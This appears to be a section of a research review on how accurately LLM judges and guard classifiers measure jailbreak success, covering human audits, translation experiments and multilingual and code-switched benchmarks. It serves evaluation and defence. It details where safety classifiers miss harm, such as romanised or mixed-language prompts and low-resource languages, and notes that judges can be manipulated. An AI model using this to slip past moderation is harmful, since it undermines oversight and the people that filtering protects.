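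The prompted judges were small models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the wording may explain some of the low recall. All four judges ran in a compressed 4-bit form, though the compressed classifier gave the same verdict as the released version on 98.7% of responses. The dataset may also favour the HarmBench classifier, since its creators built it to validate that classifier. Gao also found that all four judges can be deliberately manipulated, so accuracy on ordinary outputs does not guarantee accuracy when someone is trying to fool the judge.

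Newer small models can have the same problem. Davis and colleagues asked three of them a plain yes-or-no question about the same 596 responses. Recall was 1% for Qwen 3.5 9B, 3% for Ministral 3 8B and 59% for Gemma 4 12B. With the StrongREJECT rubric, the same models had recall of 13% to 23%, though a threshold below 0.5 would have caught more. Their method, which infers the question from the response, did better, with recall of 39% to 71% and precision of 85% to 89%, but it still understated the ASR.

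A keyword judge erred in the other direction, flagging 65% of the HarmBench responses when the true figure was 45%. On a second labelled set, from StrongREJECT, it flagged 73% when only 21% were successful jailbreaks. It overstated success by much more on the second set, partly because more of those responses were harmless.

### Refusals that stay on the topic

In one common kind of false alarm, the judge flags a refusal followed by harmless text about the same subject. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for models that take spoken input and answer in text. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned to detect whether a response fulfils a harmful request. Annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing which model had written them, whether the defence was on or what the judge had decided.

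| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge measured an ASR of 45.2% when the true figure was 37.2%, even though agreement was 90.8% and Cohen's kappa was 0.811, which many researchers would consider good. The measured ASR was too high because the judge made 43 false alarms and only 3 misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then explained the danger, offered advice on prevention or suggested a legal alternative.

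Lin and colleagues conclude that their published success rates are upper bounds and that their defence may work better than it appears to. The second conclusion is plausible if the defence makes these longer refusals more common. But the audit pools responses from defended and undefended models, so it can't show how the false alarms were divided between them.

Chang and colleagues found a much larger error of the same kind in WildGuard. They tested 150 models of about a billion parameters and counted any response that was not a refusal as a success, even if it was harmless. In an audit of 383 responses to jailbreak prompts, weighted to represent the full set, the success rate was 54.9% by WildGuard's labels and 29.7% by the annotators' labels. WildGuard's precision in identifying successes was 0.528 and its recall was 0.977. Its definition of a refusal includes redirecting the user, so a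 mismatch in definitions does not explain the gap.

WildGuard agreed with the annotators on about 80% of the coherent responses in that audit, even though it nearly doubled the success rate.

### Stronger judges

Larger or newer judges often agree well with people, but most checks of them are small. *RedDarwin* (2026) uses DeepSeek V4 Flash as its judge, which agreed with two annotators on 95% and 96% of 100 responses and counted slightly more attacks as successful than either annotator did. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares an older GPT-4 judge with a keyword judge on 100 responses labelled by three experts. The error rates imply that 38 responses were harmful and that each judge caught 33 of them. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 3 harmless responses and the keyword judge wrongly flagged 33, so they measured ASRs of 36% and 66%.

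A prompted judge's performance depends heavily on the model used. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compares three prompted judges on 279 labelled conversations. GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 of 86%, against 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen-3-8B. F1 does not show whether a judge overstates or understates the ASR, because swapping precision and recall leaves it unchanged.

Strong judges can also miss many harmful responses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial models on requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and combined three evaluators into one judge. This judge agreed with 89.0% of 600 human labels, but it missed 23.6% of harmful responses and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones as harmful.

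A jailbreak counts as universal on the leaderboard if its measured ASR exceeds 75% in at least one subject area. If the judge's error rates were the same everywhere, a jailbreak would need a true ASR of about 98% to reach that threshold on average. The leaderboard's counts of universal jailbreaks, such as 63 for Grok 4.5 under random search, may therefore be too low.

### Disagreement among the human labellers

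People often disagree about partial compliance, so the true ASR is uncertain. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses, chosen to include many on which judges disagreed. After the raters settled their differences, 108 responses remained ambiguous or partly compliant. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear responses, and Llama Guard matched it on 102.

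In another set of 1,200 responses, Chang and colleagues' two annotators had a kappa of only 0.65 on whether a response was a refusal. On 152 responses, one annotator chose "refusal" and the other chose "harmless compliance", and the same annotator chose "refusal" in 145 of those cases. The study counted harmless compliance as a success, so using only the other annotator's labels would have raised the human-labelled attack success rate and made the judge look less biased.

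Some benchmarks can't be used to measure this disagreement for most of their labels, because only one person labelled each response. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used 859 labelled responses to choose its panel of judges. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40, but each of the rest had a single reviewer. Judge accuracy measured on those 859 responses would probably be too high, because the same responses were used to choose the judges.

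### Which way the errors run

English audits find that judges both overstate and understate attack success rate (ASR). The error rates below come from the audits' published rates and counts. The last column gives each judge's crossing point. A judge overstates ASR when the true ASR is below this point and understates it when the true ASR is above.

| Audit | Judge | False-positive rate | Share of harm missed | Errors cancel at |
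|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | WildGuard | 37% | 2% | 94% |
| Lin and colleagues | Fine-tuned Mistral | 14% | 2% | 89% |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 16% | 3% | 86% |
| Gao | Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| Timm and colleagues | Three evaluators combined | 2% | 24% | 9% |
| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 1% | 83% | 1% |

The three fine-tuned judges would overstate almost any realistic ASR, while the combined evaluators and the Qwen judge would understate most realistic ASRs. The type of judge does not by itself determine the direction of the error, since the prompted DeepSeek judge slightly overstated success. The figures also come from different mixes of responses. HarmBench's classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses in Gao's sample, but only 30% of the harmful Best-of-N responses that at least one judge had flagged in *Escaping Alignment*. A judge that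 overstates the ASR in one English test may therefore understate it in another English test.

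## Translation experiments that hold the content fixed and change the language

Human-labelled audits are expensive in English and harder to arrange in Telugu or Igbo. Translation experiments don't need these labels. A researcher translates a response and gives both versions to the same judge. If the translation is faithful, the two versions are equally harmful, and a judge that gives them different verdicts must be wrong about one of them.

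### What a changed verdict measures

Suppose a judge labels 200 English responses and their Hindi translations. It passes 18 responses in English but flags them in Hindi, and does the reverse with 6 others. Its verdict changes on 24 of the 200 responses, a flip rate of 12%. One of the two verdicts in each flipped pair is wrong, so at least 24 of the 400 verdicts, or 6%, are errors. The judge flags 12 more responses in Hindi than in English, so the measured ASR is 6 points higher in Hindi. The true ASR is the same in both languages by design, so the judge's errors account for the whole gap.

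The design cannot detect errors that a judge makes in every language. For example, a judge that passes every output is perfectly consistent across languages but misses all the harm. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (*Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, 2024) had three small models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties. The models' average score for consistency across languages was 99%, but only about 49% of their ratings matched human ones. The consistency score also understates differences between languages, because it is one minus the variance of accuracy between them. A judge whose accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points still scores 99%.

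### Consistency on general tasks

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) is the broadest of these experiments, though it does not concern safety. It used parallel text from five tasks, covering 25 languages in total: questions about a passage, school mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, all from an older generation. The closest similarity to safety judging is the format of one test, in which the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is correct.

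Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa. They report an average of about 0.3, but the individual results they list average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

These values are low partly because every answer in the test was a correct reference answer. A good judge would accept nearly all of them, which lowers kappa. On the passage questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers and had a kappa of 0.14, while GPT-4o accepted 92.0% and had a kappa of 0.37. These figures imply that verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 91% for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o changed its verdict more often despite its higher kappa. The test also can't measure how often a judge accepts wrong answers, because it included none.

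Verdicts agreed with the English ones most in European languages and least in low-resource languages. On the mathematics questions, Llama's Telugu and English verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. On translation, for example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen was more consistent than the 72-billion version. Aya, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, had no clear advantage either, although a comparison between different models cannot isolate the effect of that training.

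The grading instructions also affected agreement. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades on the passage questions raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32. Adding detailed rules for each grade then lowered it to 0.22.

The weakness in low-resource languages also appears with newer judges and professional translations. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.1, to choose between two answers to exam questions. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the models did little better than guessing.

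### Safety verdicts in six languages

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, applied the design to safety. GPT-4o mini answered 356 English queries, and Google Translate put each query and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six judges then gave yes-or-no verdicts on safety, refusal, helpfulness, warnings, explanation and cultural sensitivity.

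Three hundred of the queries asked for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether an applicant should get a credit card. The other 56 were about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The table shows how consistent each judge's safety verdicts were across the six languages. Overlap is the raw agreement rate, and alpha is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Advice: overlap | Advice: alpha | Violence: overlap | Violence: alpha |
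|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.25% | 0.46 | 94.67% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | undefined | 84.61% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.04% | 0.58 | 93.82% | 0.76 |
| Command-A | 98.67% | 0.09 | 94.62% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.07% | 0.51 | 97.39% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.75% | 0.29 | 95.47% | 0.75 |

On advice, Command-A had an overlap of 98.67% but an alpha of only 0.09. These figures imply that it gave the rarer verdict less than 1% of the time. When it gave that verdict in one language, it repeated it on the translation only about one time in ten. Its measured rate of unsafe advice would be nearly the same in every language, but it would flag different responses in each. GPT-4o mini gave every piece of advice the same verdict, so its overlap is 100% and its alpha cannot be calculated. Claude Haiku had the lowest overlap and the highest alpha because it used both verdicts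 often.

A very low alpha can also exaggerate a problem. Command-A and Gemma each had an overlap of 99.89% but an alpha of zero on whether the advice was a refusal. One stray verdict among 1,800 would produce those figures.

Alpha for safety was higher on violence for every judge with a figure in both categories. But GPT-4o mini had mostly refused the violence queries or given standard disclaimers. The result therefore shows that judges can usually recognise a translated refusal, but it provides much less evidence about whether they recognise translated instructions for causing harm.

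Some of the inconsistency may have little to do with language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini reword each piece of English advice in ten ways. Gemini's safety verdicts matched in 78% of comparisons between rewordings, compared with 87% between translations. Some rewordings made the advice more forceful or more cautious, which could justify a different verdict. The judges also ran at their default randomness settings, so chance may explain some of the changes in verdict.

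When verdicts differ, the English one can be wrong. In one example, the tested model predicted a credit score between 700 and 750 for a woman, with no explanation or disclaimer. Gemini rated the English version safe and the Hindi version unsafe, and a human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

### Disagreement between judges and what a jury can fix

Judges often disagree about the same text, even in English. On the safety of regulated advice, agreement among the six judges (alpha) was slightly below zero in every language. Claude Haiku labelled most of this advice unsafe, explaining that a model should not give it at all, while the others usually judged it safe. Translating every response into English would not resolve this disagreement, because the judges differ on what counts as unsafe.

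For violence, alpha between judges on whether a response was safe was 0.60 in English, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu, although raw agreement was between 89% and 92% in all three. Part of that decline could be chance, since there were only 56 responses per language. Alpha on whether a response was a refusal was about 0.9 in all six languages.

Judges agree much better in some multilingual tests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 among three judges on 9,450 responses. Even so, replacing the main judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised GPT-4o mini's measured jailbreak rate from 6.6% to 9.7%.

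Two judges can also agree well overall but disagree more in particular languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges on about 315 responses in each of ten languages. GPT-4o counted 9 unsafe responses in English and Haiku counted 8. In Korean the counts were 34 and 49, and in Javanese 33 and 46. In Swahili they nearly agreed on the number of unsafe responses (129 and 133), but GPT-4o labeled 94 of the rest invalid and Haiku labeled 71. The invalid label can include deflections.

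One proposed remedy is a jury, which takes the majority vote of several judges. Fu and Liu tested one made up of Llama, Qwen and Aya. On yes-or-no verdicts, the jury's kappa was 0.12 to 0.25 higher than the least consistent judge's on four tasks and slightly lower on translation. It beat the most consistent judge on only two of the five tasks, and on none when the judges gave grades. A jury therefore helps a tester who might otherwise pick the least consistent judge, but a tester who can identify the most consistent one may do better using it alone.

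A vote can also make verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate, because judges can make the same errors, as the English audits found. If five judges pass regulated advice and Haiku flags it, the jury will pass it in every language, whether or not Haiku is right. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest checking how well judges agree before choosing a jury. Testers should first decide which definition of harm they want, because a jury chosen only for agreement may leave out the one judge that applies that definition.

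### Translating harmful answers back into English

Other experiments start with answers that models wrote in another language and translate them into English. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave models harmful requests and web pages that would help fulfil them. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful, and then scored English machine translations of the same answers.

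| Language and condition | Responses | Same verdict | Harmful in original | Harmful in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo request | 163 | 72.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Swahili request | 148 | 83.1% | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| Lao request | 75 | 82.7% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| Haitian Creole request | 76 | 94.7% | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Instruction to answer in Igbo | 169 | 85.8% | 47.9% | 57.4% |
| Instruction to answer in Swahili | 171 | 90.1% | 49.7% | 49.1% |

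The researchers balanced the samples by original verdict, so these percentages are not attack success rates. In five of the six samples, GPT-4o labelled more answers harmful after translation. The shift was statistically significant in both Igbo samples and in the first Swahili one.

One explanation is that GPT-4o misses harm in Igbo. Another is that translation turns a garbled answer into fluent English that seems more useful to a criminal. Results with a second translation system give some support to the idea that wording affects the verdict. For answers to Igbo requests, GPT-4o's verdicts on the two English translations matched only 72.6% of the time, about as often as its verdicts on the original and either translation.

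A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled fewer of the original answers harmful than GPT-4o did in all four languages. If Gemini was right, GPT-4o was already overstating harm before translation. Native speakers did not label the answers in these languages, so it is unclear which judge was closer to the truth. Most of the labels that changed after translation were for borderline answers. When only scores of 4 or 5 counted as harmful, agreement between original and translation was about 90% or higher.

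It is therefore unsettled whether testers should translate responses before judging them. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) left responses untranslated because judging was more accurate that way in preliminary tests, but it tested none of these four languages.

### Code-switched and romanised versions

The same method can also test mixed-language text. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) applied it to 419 items from LLMBar, a benchmark in which a judge picks the answer that better follows an instruction. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each instruction and both answers in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English. Switching from English to the mixed version changed 10.7% to 12.9% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and switching to Chinese changed 11.1% to 14.4%.

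A judge may be unstable even in English. When Yin swapped the order of the two answers, the judges changed their choice 12.1% of the time in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text. This instability does not fully explain the effect of language, because all four judges were also 3 to 6 points less accurate on mixed text than on English when scored against LLMBar's correct labels. The test measured answer quality, not safety, and mixed languages in the instruction as well as the answers.

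The closest safety experiment, *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026), varied the language of prompts rather than responses. It put the same requests into Bangla script, romanised Bangla, and Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Six general language models, used as prompt classifiers, labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts safe in Bangla script, 49.1% in mixed text and 63.4% in romanised text. PolyGuard, a multilingual moderation classifier, missed 32.7%, 35.2% and 60.4%, in the same order. Llama Guard 3, however, missed fewer prompts in romanised Bangla than in Bangla script. If judges were similarly bad at classifying romanised responses, they would understate the ASR of a model that answered in romanised Bangla.

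Artificially mixed text may be easier for judges than text people mix themselves. Kabir and colleagues replaced about 40% of the words in each prompt with aligned words from a translation, without following the grammar of natural code-switching. A language model can write more fluent mixtures, but annotators in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found that its Hindi-English text often used Hindi script where people writing casually would use Latin letters. A test built from such text could leave out romanisation, which caused most of the trouble in Bangla.

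### Translated English and native answers

Translated text can also differ from native text in ways that affect a judge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, asked GPT-4o to choose between a human-written answer and the same answer machine-translated into another language and back. GPT-4o's bias towards the back-translated version was small in high-resource languages and much larger in low-resource ones. A judge that responds to the style of translated text may behave differently when a model writes in the language directly.

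The mix of responses also differs between translated English outputs and those a model writes directly in another language. Nawal and colleagues used another model to classify non-harmful answers from small models that had to write in Chinese or Hindi. It classed 40.0% as genuine refusals and 51.5% as language-related deflections or failed answers. A set of translated English refusals would contain few of these deflections and failures, so a judge could be consistent on the translations and still mislabel much of what a model writes directly in the other language.

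Instead of translating answers, researchers can have models write in each language under identical settings. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, did this with customer-service dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. They report that a judge's rankings of six models by coherence were almost unrelated between languages. However, the average scores they list put the models in nearly the same order in all three, so the evidence for instability is weak. This design also lacks the main advantage of translation, which is that the content stays fixed. If a judge gives different scores to answers written separately in two languages, the answers themselves may differ.

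## Labelled benchmarks of moderation classifiers on non-English and code-switched text

When a judge gives a text and its translation different verdicts, a tester without labels can't tell which verdict is wrong. Labelled benchmarks give the correct verdict for each item, so they can show whether a classifier misses harm or raises false alarms. Most multilingual ones test moderation classifiers. In the benchmarks below, the code-switched text consists of prompts, not responses.

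### Where the text and the labels come from

Translating labelled English text and keeping the labels avoids the expense of annotating each language separately. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build PolyGuardPrompts, which contains 29,000 prompt-response pairs in 17 languages. GPT-4o translated the English items, which came from an existing safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and each translation kept the label of its original.

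Translation seems to change labels little. Kumar and colleagues asked speakers of the 16 other languages to label a sample of originals and translations, 50 items per language. The majority labels for the two versions agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. But alpha between annotators was only 0.46, so many of the labels are debatable in any language.

A translated benchmark that reuses the original labels also inherits their errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its classifier's measured miss rate on an English benchmark fell from 9.5% to 3.1% after its developers cleaned the labels, with no change to the classifier. In a translated benchmark, each wrong label would count against a classifier once per language.

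Synthetic code-switched text is also usually made from parallel translations. Kabir and colleagues swapped aligned words to make theirs for Bangla, while Gupta and colleagues describe giving a language model rules about where a switch may occur. With either method, copying the original label assumes that the mixed text has kept its meaning.

Text written directly in a language avoids translation but needs new labels, which often come from other models. Kumar and colleagues added about 430,000 real conversations to PolyGuard's training data and had GPT-4o label them. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write prompts and responses in 13 language varieties, and kept an item only if at least four of five models agreed on its label. Human annotators agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time, so even a perfect judge might score below 100%.

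### Code-switched attack prompts in 2024

Yoo and colleagues released the best-known code-switched test set in June 2024. They began with 315 harmful English prompts that people had already translated into nine other languages. For each prompt, GPT-4o received all ten versions and a definition of code-switching, then combined the versions into one. The resulting prompts mix nearly eight languages on average, and English supplies 21% of the tokens, about twice the share of any other language. Hardly anyone writes like this, so the set is a stress test and doesn't represent ordinary bilingual writing.

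Yoo and colleagues used these prompts to attack models. Yang, Roth and colleagues tested four moderation classifiers on them in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (October 2024). They published F1 scores, which can be converted to counts of missed prompts. Every prompt in the set is harmful, so a classifier can't raise a false alarm and its F1 depends only on how many prompts it misses.

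| Classifier | Caught in English (of 315) | Caught when code-switched (of 315) |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 282 (90%) | 239 (76%) |
| MD-Judge | 270 (86%) | 104 (33%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 211 (67%) | 190 (60%) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 190 (60%) | 144 (46%) |

MD-Judge was nearly the best classifier in English but the worst on mixed-language text. It did even worse on prompts translated entirely into another language, catching roughly 23% of them.

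Aegis-Defensive looks the most robust partly because it flags too much. Yang and colleagues found that it had a high false-positive rate in low-resource languages. Over-flagging helped its score on XSafety, which contains only unsafe prompts, and its F1 there was higher in other languages (73%) than in English (68%). On the Aegis dataset, which also includes safe prompts, its F1 fell from 85% in English to 67% in Bengali and Swahili.

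### PolyGuard and the odd result on Aegis

PolyGuard is also the name of the classifiers that Kumar and colleagues released in April 2025. They trained the classifiers on 1.91 million examples in the same 17 languages, 1.47 million of them machine translations. They compared PolyGuard with other classifiers on Yoo and colleagues' attack prompts, which they labelled automatically, and on English, translated and code-switched versions of the Aegis dataset. The table gives F1 in percent.

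| Classifier | Attack prompts: English | Attack prompts: code-switched | Aegis: English | Aegis: translated | Aegis: code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5 7B) | 94 | 89 | 88 | 83 | 85 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 91 | 81 | 84 | 75 | 80 |
| MD-Judge | 91 | 50 | 83 | 43 | 74 |
| Google Moderation | 83 | 82 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| OpenAI Omni | 83 | 74 | 73 | 64 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80 | 80 | 67 | 62 | 67 |

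On Aegis, every classifier except Google's scored higher on the code-switched version than on the translated one. This is probably because the mixed text still contains English words, though Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation. A classifier that works mainly in English can detect a few alarming English words in a mixed sentence, but a sentence translated into Swahili contains no such words.

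The individual scores fit this explanation. MD-Judge's score fell the most in translation and recovered the most when the prompts included English words again. Google's classifier did almost as well on translations as on English, so it had little to recover. Another possibility is that the two versions weight languages differently, since the translated average includes Bengali and Swahili, where classifiers are weakest. Removing the English words from the mixed prompts and scoring them again would help separate the two explanations. If the English words matter, classifiers may do worse on mixtures without English, such as Korean with Japanese, than these benchmarks suggest.

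### Current classifiers on multilingual responses

Newer classifiers are better at judging responses, which determine whether an attack succeeded. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced a classifier that supports 119 languages and dialects. Chinese and English make up almost half of its training data, and all languages outside the 13 most common together make up less than 6%. The team machine-translated examples into only 15 additional languages. For most of the 119, the classifier must therefore rely largely on the language abilities of the underlying Qwen3 model.

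*OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 scores by language for the responses in PolyGuardPrompts. A selection follows, in percent.

| Classifier | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Russian | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 | 78 | 77 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 77 | 69 | 64 | 66 | 71 | 70 |
| WildGuard 7B | 75 | 71 | 44 | 65 | 72 | 59 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 69 | 65 |
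| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66 | 56 | 47 | 52 | 56 | 52 |

Qwen3Guard's scores barely change across languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a rival classifier, also puts them between 77% and 79%. WildGuard scores 30 points lower in Arabic than in English. Llama Guard 4 scored below the older Llama Guard 3 in every language that *OpenGuardrails* lists.

The benchmark's 17 languages do not include Swahili, Amharic or Bengali, so a flat row is weak evidence about performance in low-resource languages. *X-Guard* (2025) tested a classifier on many more languages. The classifier assigned the right harm categories 49% of the time in Arabic, 20% in Amharic and 12% in Bambara. Naming the category is harder than deciding whether a text is harmful, but a drop that large suggests that the classifier often failed to capture the text's meaning.

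F1 doesn't show whether a classifier over-flags or under-flags, but *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports accuracy, precision and recall for responses pooled across PolyGuardPrompts' languages. Together, these three figures imply that about 18% of the responses are harmful, and they determine the false-positive and false-negative rates.

| Classifier or judge | False-positive rate | Share of harm missed | Share flagged (true share 18%) |
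|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 7% | 9% | 22% |
| SingGuard 8B | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 10% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 2% | 29% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.5% | 43% | 11% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.3% | 68% | 6% |

Qwen3Guard labels some text "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. The two modes have almost the same F1 in this test, 80% and 79%, but the strict mode overstates the share of harmful responses and the loose mode understates it. With these error rates, the strict mode would overstate any ASR below about 27%, while the loose mode would understate any ASR above about 7%. A tester who names only "Qwen3Guard" as the judge omits the mode, which can change the measured ASR by several percentage points.

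F1 is even less informative when nearly everything in a benchmark is harmful. Bai and colleagues also tested classifiers on responses from RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity dataset in which about 95% of the responses are harmful. Granite Guardian had the highest F1, 97%, because it flagged practically every response. Labelling every response harmful would have given the same score. Qwen3Guard's strict mode scored 96%, but the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 85% of the harmless responses.

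Different teams also get different scores for the same classifier on the same benchmark. Kumar and colleagues reported an F1 of 74% for PolyGuard on the responses in their benchmark, but Zhao and colleagues, who were introducing a competing classifier, measured 57%. The table above omits WildGuard because the Qwen Team measured an F1 of 75% for it on English responses from its own test set, while Bai and colleagues measured only 52%. Differences in input format could explain these gaps, which are larger than most of the gaps between languages.

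### Responses on the borderline

The responses in *BabelSafe* are much harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues drew their definitions of harm from 17 regional regulatory sources in the original languages. They had Qwen3-8B answer harmful requests without openly malicious wording, and paired those answers with safe ones that engage with the request and then redirect it.

Most classifiers missed nearly all the unsafe responses. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 3% of them and Llama Guard 3 8B caught 5%, both with almost no false alarms. Using either as the judge would give a measured attack success rate close to zero, however the attacked model responded. PolyGuard caught 24% but also flagged 17% of the safe responses. The smallest Llama Guard 3 flagged 45% of both the safe and the unsafe responses, which is no better than guessing.

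Much of this failure may come from definitions rather than language, because the classifiers learned general lists of harms while the labels follow particular regulations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each response, caught 44% with no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter classifier, which also received the rules, caught 49%. Its F1 varied only from 62% in German to 68% in French and Spanish, with English at 66%. Borderline responses were therefore hard for it in every language, and a tester who saw only the low Korean score might wrongly attribute the errors to Korean.

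### Harmless text that looks harmful

Many benchmarks contrast harmful text with harmless text on unrelated subjects, so a classifier can score well by detecting alarming words. Balani and Panda (September 2026) removed this shortcut in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to separate harmful English prompts from harmless ones. They then applied it without retraining to translations in nine languages.

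In the easy test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. In the hard test, Balani and Panda used XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They compared the probe's AUROC on the two tests. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average loss from the easy to the hard test was:

- 0.003 in English
- 0.017 in the high-resource languages (French, Spanish and Mandarin)
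- 0.042 in the mid-resource languages (Vietnamese, Arabic and Hindi)
- 0.276 in the low-resource languages (Swahili, Telugu and Amharic)

On the hard test, AUROC was 0.997 in English, 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu, and 0.56 in Amharic. Random guessing would score 0.5. For a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, AUROC dropped by an average of 0.251 in the low-resource languages.

Poor translation does not fully explain the result. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts had almost the same translation quality, measured by translating them back into English, yet the losses were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. How finely the tokeniser splits each language may also matter, since Qwen's uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. Once Balani and Panda accounted for both factors, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant, but nine languages are too few to establish the cause.

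With this loss of separation, harmless prompts with alarming words score about as high as harmful ones, so the probe should raise more false alarms. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width and a tester sets the threshold to catch 90% of harmful prompts, the probe would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the harmless lookalikes at the English AUROC, but more than half in Swahili or Telugu. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the probe would then miss more harmful prompts.

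Jailbreak tests produce many harmless responses that resemble harmful ones. For example, a refusal that names the dangerous substance and explains the risk uses much of the same vocabulary as an answer that complies. Refusals of this kind misled the judge in Lin and colleagues' audit. Balani and Panda tested a probe on prompts, so their numbers do not apply to judges. But if judges have the same weakness as the probe, they would overstate the attack success rate most for well-defended models in low-resource languages, where harmless responses are common.

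### One threshold, different error rates

A classifier can also err more in another language because its scores shift. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless responses form two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. An English threshold halfway between them flags 84% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones. If every score is half a standard deviation lower in another language, the same threshold flags 69% and 7%. With a true attack success rate of 20% in both languages, the measured rate would be 30% in English and 19% in the other.

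Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, scored harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages using the activations of three models. The scores still separated the two groups well in most low-resource languages, but harmful prompts scored lower there than in high-resource ones. Thresholds from high-resource languages often fitted badly, and calibrating with one or two labelled examples of each kind in the target language often improved the results. For a classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B, one-shot calibration raised balanced accuracy on IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, from 56% to 71%.

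Balani and Panda object that Aziz and colleagues used harmless prompts that were easy to recognise. The two findings are compatible, because scores can shift on ordinary text while harmless text that looks harmful scores the same as harmful text. A local threshold corrects the shift, but no threshold can separate overlapping scores, so a tester who chooses one using only obvious examples may wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

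Moving the threshold also does little if a classifier nearly always reports high confidence. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions, including wrong ones, with 90% to 100% confidence. More recently, Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate classifiers they tested but made more errors with over 90% confidence than their own classifier did. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% would not correct those errors.

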